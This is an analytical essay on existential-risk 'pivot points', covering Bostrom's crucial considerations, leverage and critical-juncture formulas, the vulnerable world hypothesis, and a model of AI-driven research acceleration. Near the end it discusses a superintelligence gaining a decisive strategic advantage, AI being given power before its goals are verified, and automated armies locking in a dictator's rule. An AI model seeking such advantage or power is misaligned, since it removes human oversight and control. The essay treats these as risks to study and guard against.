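# Existential-risk pivot points in this century and the value of thinking about them early

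## Bostrom's 2014 suggestion and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Some writers think this probability depends heavily on a few decisions or short periods, and that one or more of these pivot points may fall in this century. If they are right, people alive now may be able to affect how the whole future goes. It would then matter a good deal whether they can see such a decision coming, and whether thinking about it early helps.

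These questions belong to macrostrategy, which *Macrostrategy*, a reference entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, defines as the study of how present actions could affect humanity in the very long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field, and it was a core area of work at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he founded. He made his suggestion about pivot points in passing, during a 2014 talk on another subject. Derek Parfit had already expressed the general idea when he wrote of a "hinge of history", but Bostrom joined it to a remark about how recently people had become able to think about such things.

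The definition of existential catastrophe is also largely Bostrom's. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, as extremely horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. In the 2014 talk, he also counted as a catastrophe the case in which a civilisation survives and gains access to the resources of the wider universe, but fails to use them for anything good.

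### Crucial considerations and expected value

Bostrom gave the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* on 9 July 2014 at Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism at All Souls College, Oxford. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He warned that the talk was "very much a work in progress" and that parts of it would be muddled. He wanted to understand why new arguments keep overturning people's conclusions about how to do good on the largest scale.

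A crucial consideration is one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts, rather than call for a small correction as an ordinary consideration would. Bostrom illustrated this with a hiker crossing a forest with a map and a compass. The hiker works out how much water to pour away to lighten the load and corrects the heading by a degree here and there, then finds that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle might have turned by any amount, so the hiker loses confidence in everything worked out from it, however carefully. Bostrom had introduced the term in a 2007 article on technological revolutions, where, as EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* recounts, he worried that "our noblest and most carefully considered attempts" to change the world might be pushing it the wrong way.

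For utilitarians, who want to bring about as much wellbeing as possible, he offered a tighter version that uses the notion of expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV(action) = Σ probability(outcome, given the action) × value(outcome)

Bostrom used voting as an example. Suppose that one vote has a one in five million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better candidate would improve fifty million lives by an amount *b* each. The vote then has an expected value of 50,000,000 × *b* ÷ 5,000,000, or 10*b*, which is ten times the benefit to a single person and may well be worth a walk to the polling station. But the talk also included the point that one vote can decide the election only if the result is close, and in a close election about half the voters back the wrong candidate.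 So either the candidates hardly differ in merit, or voters are very bad at judging merit. Both possibilities remove most of the vote's expected value. If the candidates hardly differ, *b* is close to zero. If voters judge badly, your own vote is about as likely to do harm as good, unless you have some reason to think yourself an exception.

Under the narrower definition, a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some broad goal. Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposing directions.

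### Why he brought up a pivot point

Bostrom gave four reasons why altruists run into so many crucial considerations, while people who want a healthy family and a successful career mostly do not. The first is that billions of people have pursued those ordinary goals and learned from the results, and evolution has probably fitted human preferences to opportunities that humans can take. Utilitarians have no such record to draw on, since most of what they care about lies billions of years away, in civilisations that nobody has seen. The second is that utilitarians have trouble defining their goal. If the universe may be infinite, for instance, they need a way to compare infinite quantities of value and to make sense of anyone adding to them. The third reason is nearness to a pivot point, and the fourth is the recent discovery of new tools for thinking.

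Anyone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do now, faces the same difficulties. Bostrom did not use the word in the talk, but the utilitarian he described is a longtermist in practice. The Bank of England's *One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom* (2016), a notice of a later talk on macrostrategy, mentions a "time-neutral" altruistic aim, meaning that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes. Ordinary preferences do not work like this. As Bostrom pointed out, hardly anyone values living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred. A person with ordinary preferences therefore has much less at stake in a pivot point than a longtermist, though she may still want to avoid dying in one.

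Bostrom said one might think that we are "kind of close, not super close, but close to ...", which would give people now special opportunities to influence the long-term future. On this view, humanity is still too far from the pivot for the best course of action to be obvious, but near enough that people can perhaps "begin to perceive some contours of the apparatus that will shape the future". His example was superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It might be the pivot point or one of several, and there might be other existential-risk pivot points. He added that people may be "barely just beginning" to be able to think about such things, and that this ability brings in a set of new considerations that might be very important.

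The transcripts differ on how much of this Bostrom placed in the present century. In the version of Pablo Stafforini's transcript on Bostrom's website, the words "that we will confront in this century" apply to superintelligence. In a closer transcription on Stafforini's own site, Bostrom mentions the century only in a bracketed aside about the other existential-risk pivot points and gives no date for superintelligence. An edited text on the Effective Altruism Forum again places superintelligence in this century. Because brackets can't be heard, the transcriber's placement of them is weak evidence of what Bostrom meant.

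Bostrom's slides do not settle the matter. Under the heading "Semi-nearness to historical pivot point", he wrote, again with an "if", that people near such a point may have special opportunities to influence the long-term future. He did not mention a century or superintelligence on that slide. A slide near the end of the deck gives some idea of what the other pivot points might involve. It lists hazardous future technologies, including machine intelligence, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and geoengineering, and its last four entries all read "Unknown".

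### What he did not argue

Bostrom offered this only as something "one might think". He did not define a pivot point or give a probability that one is near. He was not yet recommending anything, only explaining why people should expect to keep finding arguments that upset their plans if they have only just become able to think about the events that will shape the future. That explanation does not show how much good such thinking does.

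Other parts of the talk come a little closer to an argument. Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and travel through space for even longer, but it cannot stay in between for long. He thought humanity's present condition is similarly unstable. The longer the period one considers, the greater the chance that humanity either goes extinct or reaches technological maturity and spreads beyond Earth. This is a reason to expect a decisive period at some point, but it doesn't show which century that will be.

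Bostrom also guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, partly because AI would then come later and leave more time for preparation, "of which there is a great need". Wanting more time for preparation doesn't imply believing that an hour of it now does more good than an hour of it later.

His practical advice leaves the same gap. He had no "crisp answer" about what people should do if they suspect they have missed a crucial consideration. As partial remedies, he suggested avoiding hasty and especially irrevocable acts, investing in more analysis, changing expected values by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, and building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. All of this would be reasonable even if there were no pivot point within a thousand years. None of it depends on being early, and the warning against haste weighs slightly against it.

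He went further in *Superintelligence*, the book he published in the same year. In a passage that the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes, Bostrom describes a discovery as moving information from a later time to an earlier one. The discoverer's contribution is therefore the benefit of having the answer sooner. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter, that benefit is small for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer. The benefit is large for questions about AI safety, so Bostrom favours working on time-sensitive problems. Haggstrom concludes that a mathematician who values deep theorems for their own sake may do far more for them by helping to develop AI or enhance human cognition than by proving theorems today.

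This argument gives people a reason to find certain answers before a deadline, but not to find them early. If nobody can use an answer until the deadline, one that arrives thirty years ahead is worth no more than one that arrives a year ahead. The case for early thinking needs a further premise, for example that nobody can hurry the work, or that the first ideas in a field influence the people who enter it later.

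### Three claims that can fail separately

As a case for thinking about pivot points early, then, the suggestion needs three claims:

1. At least one decision that greatly changes the probability of existential catastrophe falls in this century.
2. People can identify that decision, or its rough shape, beforehand.
3. Thinking about it early has an unusually large effect on how it goes.

Bostrom suggested, with all the hedges above, that such a decision may be close. He hinted that people can identify it when he spoke of making out contours. He did not make the claim about the effect of early thinking in the talk, so anyone who wants to use it has to argue for it themselves.

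One of these could be true without the others. A decisive choice might fall in 2060 but look like routine licensing to the officials who make it, so the century would be pivotal and nobody would have prepared. Or everybody might see the decision coming for decades, but all the useful thinking might be done in the last two years, by people who know what the technology looks like and can discard most of the earlier work. It is even possible that no pivot point arrives for three hundred years and that work done now still matters a great deal then, because people today set up institutions that last that long.

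Arguments on this subject tend to treat one claim as if it established another. *Superintelligence 29* includes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who explained why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He said that might happen in hundreds of years, or perhaps thousands, that working on it now would be like working on overpopulation on Mars, and that he did not know how to do so productively. But the distance of a problem does not establish that early work on it is useless, since people may be able to make progress on a distant problem and unable to make progress on a near one.

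One reader who commented on the summary found Ng's position somewhat reasonable but objected to the comparison with overpopulation on Mars. The reader thought overpopulation would show pretty clear signs, whereas the point at which technical work on AI safety becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come too late. This objection concerns whether people would recognise that point, so it would stand even if Ng's dates were wrong by centuries.

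A plan that depends on all three claims needs all of them to be true, so their probabilities have to be multiplied. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a pivot point falls in this century, a 50% chance that people could identify it if it did, and a 50% chance that early thinking would then have an unusually large effect. The chance that all three are true is one in eight. That might be enough to justify the plan, since the entire future of humanity is at stake and the thinking costs a few salaries. But large stakes raise the expected value of thinking only to the extent that the thinking changes the probability of catastrophe. The dispute is about how much it changes that probability, which the size of the future does not settle.

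## What makes a decision pivotal

A decision is pivotal when a great deal depends on which way it goes. Take a decision between two options, *a* and *b*, where *a* is the safer one. Its leverage is the difference that the choice makes to the probability of existential catastrophe, multiplied by what is at stake:

leverage = [P(catastrophe, given *b*) − P(catastrophe, given *a*)] × V

V is the value of the future if there is no catastrophe. It depends on how much risk comes later, but it is roughly the same for two decisions made at about the same time, so one can compare those decisions by the first term alone.

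In the formula, leverage depends on how much a choice changes the probability of catastrophe, not on how high that probability is. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the best available choice lowers this to 19.9%. Another has a 5% chance under one choice and 2% under the other. The first danger is much worse, but the decision about it has a leverage of only 0.1 percentage points times V. The decision about the second has a leverage of 3 percentage points times V, so it is thirty times as pivotal. A high level of risk is therefore not enough to make a decision pivotal. It isn't necessary either, because people in a perfectly safe world would face a decision just as pivotal as the second if they were choosing whether to build something with a 3% chance of destroying them.

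MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, applies the same reasoning to the "time of perils", a limited period of unusually high existential risk that gives way to lasting safety if humanity survives it. He points out that if nobody could reduce the risk, living in such a period would be of historical interest but would not affect what we ought to do.

The formula is crude in that it uses the same V for both options, so a choice that makes the surviving civilisation ten per cent better without changing the probability of catastrophe has no leverage. A mediocre world constitution presumably wouldn't count as a catastrophe, though a million-year tyranny would. Including the constitution would mean comparing the full expected values of the two options, which requires putting a value on every kind of future.

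A decision's leverage is also distinct from any particular person's influence over it. Suppose a campaigner can raise the chance that governments choose the safer option for the 5% danger from 50% to 51%. She lowers the probability of catastrophe by a hundredth of 3 points, or 0.03 points. An official with complete control over the decision about the 20% danger can lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points, more than three times as much, although that decision is far less pivotal.

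### Pivotal times and influential people

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do then if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. He wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or pass it on to successors, so he needs a measure he can compare across dates. He takes it from a model by Philip Trammell, in which the good a philanthropist does depends on how much she spends, how fast the returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at the time, which MacAskill uses as influentialness. He then applies the measure to people as well as times, because a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to opportunities that exist elsewhere in the same year.

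MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but was in no position to know it. He says she lived at a pivotal time but was not influential, because she couldn't turn her resources into large amounts of expected value. His 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an early version of the chapter, gives a more concrete example. Hunter-gatherers could have done more than people today to speed up technological progress, but they could not have known that innovation was a good way to benefit the distant future. MacAskill acknowledges in the post that he is combining two ideas, only one of which is how pivotal a moment is.

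The 5% danger shows how a decision-maker's knowledge affects the risk. If she decides by tossing a coin, the chance of catastrophe is 3.5%, the average of 5% and 2%. If she has a 60% chance of picking the safer option, the risk is 3.2%, and with an 80% chance it is 2.6%. Her improvement over the coin toss grows from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the decision's leverage, the gap between 5% and 2%, stays at 3 points. MacAskill uses the same 60% and 80% figures to argue that someone with a 60% chance of using resources well should give them to someone with an 80% chance, even at some loss.

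Mogensen (2022) points out a difficulty here in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill says that influentialness concerns how much good people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they said nothing. MacAskill also says that the probabilities in "expected good" are ours. But if we use our probabilities to work out how much good people in the past could have done, their ignorance doesn't reduce that amount. It only reduces their knowledge of what they could have done, so the hunter-gatherer seems to be influential after all.

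Mogensen's proposed fix is to ask how much good a person would have done if she had tried to do the most good. Her own beliefs determine which act she would have chosen, and ours determine how much good to expect from it. This gives the answer MacAskill wants about the hunter-gatherer.

The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count a lasting change in a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen can't find a principle that separates the two. The obvious principle is that investing means using resources for the sake of the distant future, but that would make everything a longtermist does investment. Early thinking is a borderline case. Research into a decision that comes in 2060 has no effect until somebody uses it, so it could count as investment. If it does, a year in which such research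 was extremely valuable could still rank as uninfluential.

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, assessed six existing definitions and proposed a new one based on decision theory. They argued that a definition should centre human agency, bear on decisions and have implications for resources, and found that none of the six fully met all three criteria. The leverage formula does well on agency, but it has no term for resources, so it can't be used to draw up a budget.

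### Critical junctures

Many political scientists think institutions go through long stable periods, in which earlier choices make it increasingly hard to change course, and short phases in which much more is possible. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome of interest than before or after it. "Short" is relative to the length of the process that the juncture starts, so a decade might be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year.

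They suggest one way to score how critical a juncture is:

criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first factor, the "probability jump", is larger when the probability rises more and ends closer to 1. The second is "temporal leverage". A decision made years before the outcome that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can therefore be more critical than one made hours before that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first factor is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate these scores, only to notice what they are weighing when they argue.

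Two parts of this do not suit existential risk. First, a volcanic eruption could cause a large jump in probability without anyone making a choice, so leverage compares two options rather than two dates. Second, the preference for outcomes close to certainty must be dropped. It makes sense for a historian explaining something that happened, but under it a rise from 47% to 50% would score more than twice as high as a rise from 2% to 5%, even though both increase the risk to humanity by three percentage points.

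Time also needs different treatment. In the formula, T₁ covers the time up to the outcome, but Capoccia and Kelemen also describe temporal leverage as the duration of a juncture's impact. For existential catastrophe, only the duration of the impact matters, because extinction a week after a decision is as permanent as extinction a century after it. But then every such catastrophe has an enormous score, so the factor no longer helps rank decisions.

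Two of their other points also apply to existential risk. A juncture is critical for a particular thing, so a crisis that transforms a country's party system may leave its form of government untouched. Similarly, a war could overturn world politics but barely change the probability of existential catastrophe. A period is also critical if people considered a change and narrowly rejected it, so humanity might pass a pivot point without any visible change.

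### One world and no second case

Scholars of critical junctures often compare countries, where one country may have taken a path that another could have taken. Humanity as a whole has no comparable case. For single cases, scholars typically compare what happened with counterfactual alternatives, according to the *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), García-Montoya and Mahoney treat an event's probability as the share of possible worlds in which it occurs, and judge its importance by how much of the actual world would have to change to break its link with the outcome.

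Capoccia and Kelemen want to set limits on such counterfactuals. A historian might consider only options that the people involved had available, discussed and narrowly rejected, using documents to identify them. The same rule could apply to future decisions, but without documents, most of the evidence needed to apply it is missing. They also mention a rule against counterfactuals that span so much time that other things would not plausibly have stayed equal. This is a problem for claims about the very long run, because the longest-lasting effects matter most and are the hardest to trace. Extinction largely avoids the objection, because an extinct species stays extinct whatever else happens. The objection applies more strongly to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

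Definitions of "contingent" also differ. García-Montoya and Mahoney define a critical event as one that is causally important and contingent, where contingent means unexpected. By that definition, an event that people correctly predicted could not be a pivot point. Capoccia's later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, ties contingency to the choices that people really had. This report uses Capoccia's sense, because a decision can be open even when its date has been known for years.

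### Moments, periods and conditions

A pivot point may be a single decision or a short period that contains several, and a period's leverage isn't the sum of its decisions' leverages. Suppose that either of two safeguards would cut a 5% risk to 2%, and that having both is no better than having one. Once the first safeguard is in place, the decision about the second has no leverage, yet the two decisions together can reduce the risk by 3 percentage points. If the safeguards work only in combination, each decision makes a difference of 3 points provided the other safeguard is adopted, but the total reduction is still only 3 points. Someone who assesses the decisions one at a time will undervalue the period in the first case and count the same reduction twice in the second.

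Capoccia and Kelemen think that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely old or new constraints are to limit people's choices. They distinguish junctures from tipping points, where a cause that has been building up for a long time crosses a threshold. The probability of the outcome rises throughout that buildup, and no short phase gives people unusual control over it, though the last push may look decisive.

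Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which produce the outcome. If a hundred laboratories keep a pathogen capable of killing everyone and one of them has a leak, the leak is the trigger, and the pathogen's presence in so many laboratories made it possible. Preventing that leak would achieve little if another were likely within the year. The decision with the most leverage may have been to let the laboratories have the pathogen, perhaps decades earlier, when nobody was in danger.

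In a footnote about value lock-in, MacAskill writes that earlier occasions could still be very influential if they gave people a chance to prevent extinction or to shape the values of those alive when the lock-in happens. So the search for a pivot point should include these earlier occasions as well as the most dramatic event.

### Four grades of identification

People can have four levels of knowledge about a coming pivot: what kind of decision it will be, roughly when it will come, who will make it, and which option is better. Bostrom's remark about making out "contours", with superintelligence as the example, is a claim about the kind of decision, and "close, not super close" is a loose claim about when it will come.

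Knowing the kind of decision is enough to start studying how the danger works. Knowing roughly when it will come helps people choose between spending and saving, and between training students and briefing ministers. Knowing who will make it also matters, because some outcomes have no obvious decision-maker. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive and drivers gradually settle on one side of the road through many small accidents. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe rulers often settled the matter. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard. People can try to persuade a ruler, but they have no one to brief when the outcome emerges from the habits of thousands of drivers.

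People can reach these grades out of order. They know years ahead when an election will be held and who can vote in it, but Bostrom argued that they may still be bad at telling which candidate is better. Conversely, he guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, but his guess doesn't specify who would decide or when.

Without the fourth grade, the other three can lead to harm, and the harm is greater when the decision is more pivotal. A person who knows when the decision about the 5% danger will be made, and who will make it, is well placed to influence it. If she has only a 40% chance of favouring the safer option, and the officials follow her advice, the probability of catastrophe is 3.8%, compared with 3.5% if they had flipped a coin.

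## Why such decisions might fall in this century

Bostrom gave no argument in the 2014 talk for placing a pivot point in this century, but he and others have since offered several. Some concern the pace of invention or everyone living on one planet, and these apply whichever technology turns out to be dangerous. The argument about superintelligence is more specific and is the only one that includes dates.

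### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

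To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact about nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have tried to guess the reason. Bostrom expects the secret to get out in any case. In his optimistic version of what follows, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes for glass and batteries.

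The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too.

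Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened an existential catastrophe. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but sets it aside. He regards the main hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

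He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which differ in who would have to make the decisive choice. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. Examples are the battery-and-glass bomb and a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. If the same five people could make only one small, bulky nuclear device in that time, most cities would probably survive. As with the hundred laboratories that kept a deadly pathogen, the decisions with the most leverage come earlier, for example when governments decide whether to let anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine or to make people order DNA from a few closely monitored providers.

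In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that would probably survive an attack, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first might then suffer relatively little damage, and fear of the other could push either side into war. In that world, a handful of leaders would make the pivotal decision.

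A Type-2b vulnerability arises from many people's small contributions rather than the decisions of such leaders. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so that ordinary driving and farming would heat it by 15 or 20°C. One person's choice about whether to drive would make no noticeable difference, but a treaty might, if anyone were able to enforce it.

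The last type, Type-0, is a technology with a hidden risk. In 1942 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that they got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. Under slightly different physics, the decision to test the first bomb would have been the most pivotal in history, and the people who made it would have believed the test was safe.

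Whether to expect a black ball in this century depends heavily on the pace of invention. If one major invention in 5,000 is a black ball, a civilisation that makes ten major inventions a year will wait 500 years for one on average, but only 50 if it makes a hundred a year. The timing also depends on the order of inventions, because one can change how dangerous another is. A pathogen that would kill billions today might do little harm to people with better vaccines. Bostrom allows for this when he speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing, and faster progress may make both happen sooner.

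The pivotal decision may also come before the dangerous invention. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is hardly realistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He places most of his hope in much stronger policing and global governance. In some scenarios, a worldwide system of real-time surveillance would have to be running before anyone invented the technology it guarded against. But such a system could also catch every dissident, and a tyrant who controlled it might never lose power. People would risk an existential catastrophe whether or not they built it, and they would have to choose without knowing whether the dangerous technology is even possible.

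### Fast growth on a single planet

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential concerns the pace of invention. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, world output would be 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, times what it is today. The galaxy has roughly 10^67 atoms, so there would be about 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in it.

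Economic growth at anything like the present rate must end within a very short time compared with the billions of years civilisation might last. No law of physics caps output directly, because output measures value, and MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about half over twenty years without using more energy. But continued growth would eventually require a single atom to yield something worth ten billion billion of today's world economies, which is hard to imagine. While rapid growth continues, people work through the possible inventions faster than at other times, so they are more likely to come upon one that decides the future.

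MacAskill argues that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the present 10,000 years or so. If that 10% is spread evenly over the hundred centuries in this period, this century's share is one in a thousand. MacAskill accepts that the argument makes the present era special, but denies that it favours this century over others in the next few millennia.

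He also points out that fast growth makes long-term plans harder to carry out, because nobody can predict what technology will affect them. An altruist in a stable age could set up a fund for the distant future with some confidence. This is a reason to think that people today have less influence than they otherwise would, but not that fewer pivotal decisions are coming.

The single-planet argument is similar. If humanity spreads to other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that happens, so people today belong to a rare early group. One disaster could kill everyone now, whereas people on other planets would survive an asteroid hitting the Earth. Today's population and economy are small compared with those of an interstellar civilisation, so a given sum of money is a larger share of the total. People can also communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly, while a message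 to the nearest star would take about four years.

MacAskill thinks this should change people's minds substantially, but that it has limits. The annual chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. A second planet would give little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could reach it, or from a tyranny that ruled both. Humanity may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Even if people settle the rest of the solar system, light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt's diameter, so one group could still influence everyone else. People in 2500 may therefore be as well placed to shape the future as people today. A case for this century in particular, rather than the next few thousand years, requires a specific technology and some evidence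 about when it will arrive.

### From automated research to superintelligence

In the version of the argument that MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone builds an AI agent that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the agent better at improving itself further, and within days or weeks its abilities may exceed those of all humanity combined. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and that its goals would then determine how all the accessible resources of the universe are used. If its makers could control it, their preferences would determine this instead. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article on recursive self-improvement, the idea of an intelligence explosion is much older, and I. J. Good gave the best-known early statement of it in 1965.

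In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how fast technology in general would advance in the ten years after AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one. Their version of the argument requires neither a single agent nor an explosion that takes days.

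They start with how quickly AI research effort grows. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For a conservative case, they assume that training runs stop getting bigger once AI research effort matches human effort, because electrical power is limited, and that other improvements slow down. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade.

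To turn effort into progress, they use a formula from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following estimates for 1930 to 2015 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value of λ, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

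A century of progress in a decade means ten times that rate. Research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach this pace at once. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to maintain the pace while ideas get harder to find. That growth multiplies effort by about 29 over the decade, so the total increase needed is about 620-fold. A ten-millionfold increase is far more than enough, and in the conservative case the formula gives over three hundred years of progress in ten years.

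Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking accounts for 70% of research inputs and these physical inputs for 30%. If the physical inputs do not grow, thinking effort has to jump by a factor of about 80 and then grow by 57% a year. The total increase is about 7,400-fold, which they round up to 10,000-fold.

| Ten years after parity | Increase in AI research effort |
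|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress, if only thinking matters | about 620-fold |
| Needed if physical inputs stay fixed | about 7,400-fold |
| Expected in the conservative case | about 10 millionfold |
| Expected in the aggressive case, where AI also speeds up its own improvement | about 100 trillionfold |

The gap between need and supply is so large that most of the numbers could be badly wrong without changing the answer. The form of the equation matters more. With this form, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with a different formula, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Under that formula, a ten-millionfold increase in effort raises the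 growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteenfold, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas do get harder to find.

Averaging over the decade weakens the case further, because effort reaches the ten-millionfold level only at the end. If effort climbs at a steady rate, the logarithmic formula gives average technology growth of about 10.6%, seven times the usual rate, so the decade brings about seventy years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to worries of this kind that AI could design much better experiments, make more use of old data and simulate some of what people now test. They also note that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than medicine. That is plausible, but the dangers they have in mind include weapons and robots,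 which have to be built and tested, so a world that gained a century of mathematics and only a few years of engineering would face fewer of those dangers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, once AI reaches parity, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless people agree to slow down. This conclusion does not depend on AI accelerating its own improvement. For that acceleration to happen and continue, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of AI software, many times over. The acceleration would die out if, for example, the first automated researchers doubled the performance of the next generation, that generation improved its successors by a factor of only 1.5, and the extra gain kept halving after that. The whole series would multiply performance by less than five. They think there is a roughly even chance that the acceleration would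 sustain itself.

### The decisions this would bring

Faster technological progress can make decisions worse because human thinking does not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American side would probably have taken a much riskier course.

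These decisions have been called "grand challenges". One is whether to give AI systems power before anyone knows how to be sure of their goals. Another is what to do about cheap weapons, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth. Other questions sound remote today, such as who may claim the resources of other planets and star systems, and what rights a digital mind should have if its owner can copy it or switch it off.

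Several of the challenges concern lock-in. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who can desert him. An automated army and bureaucracy that obeyed only him would remove that check. Because software can be copied unchanged, his successors could also preserve the same values. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it.

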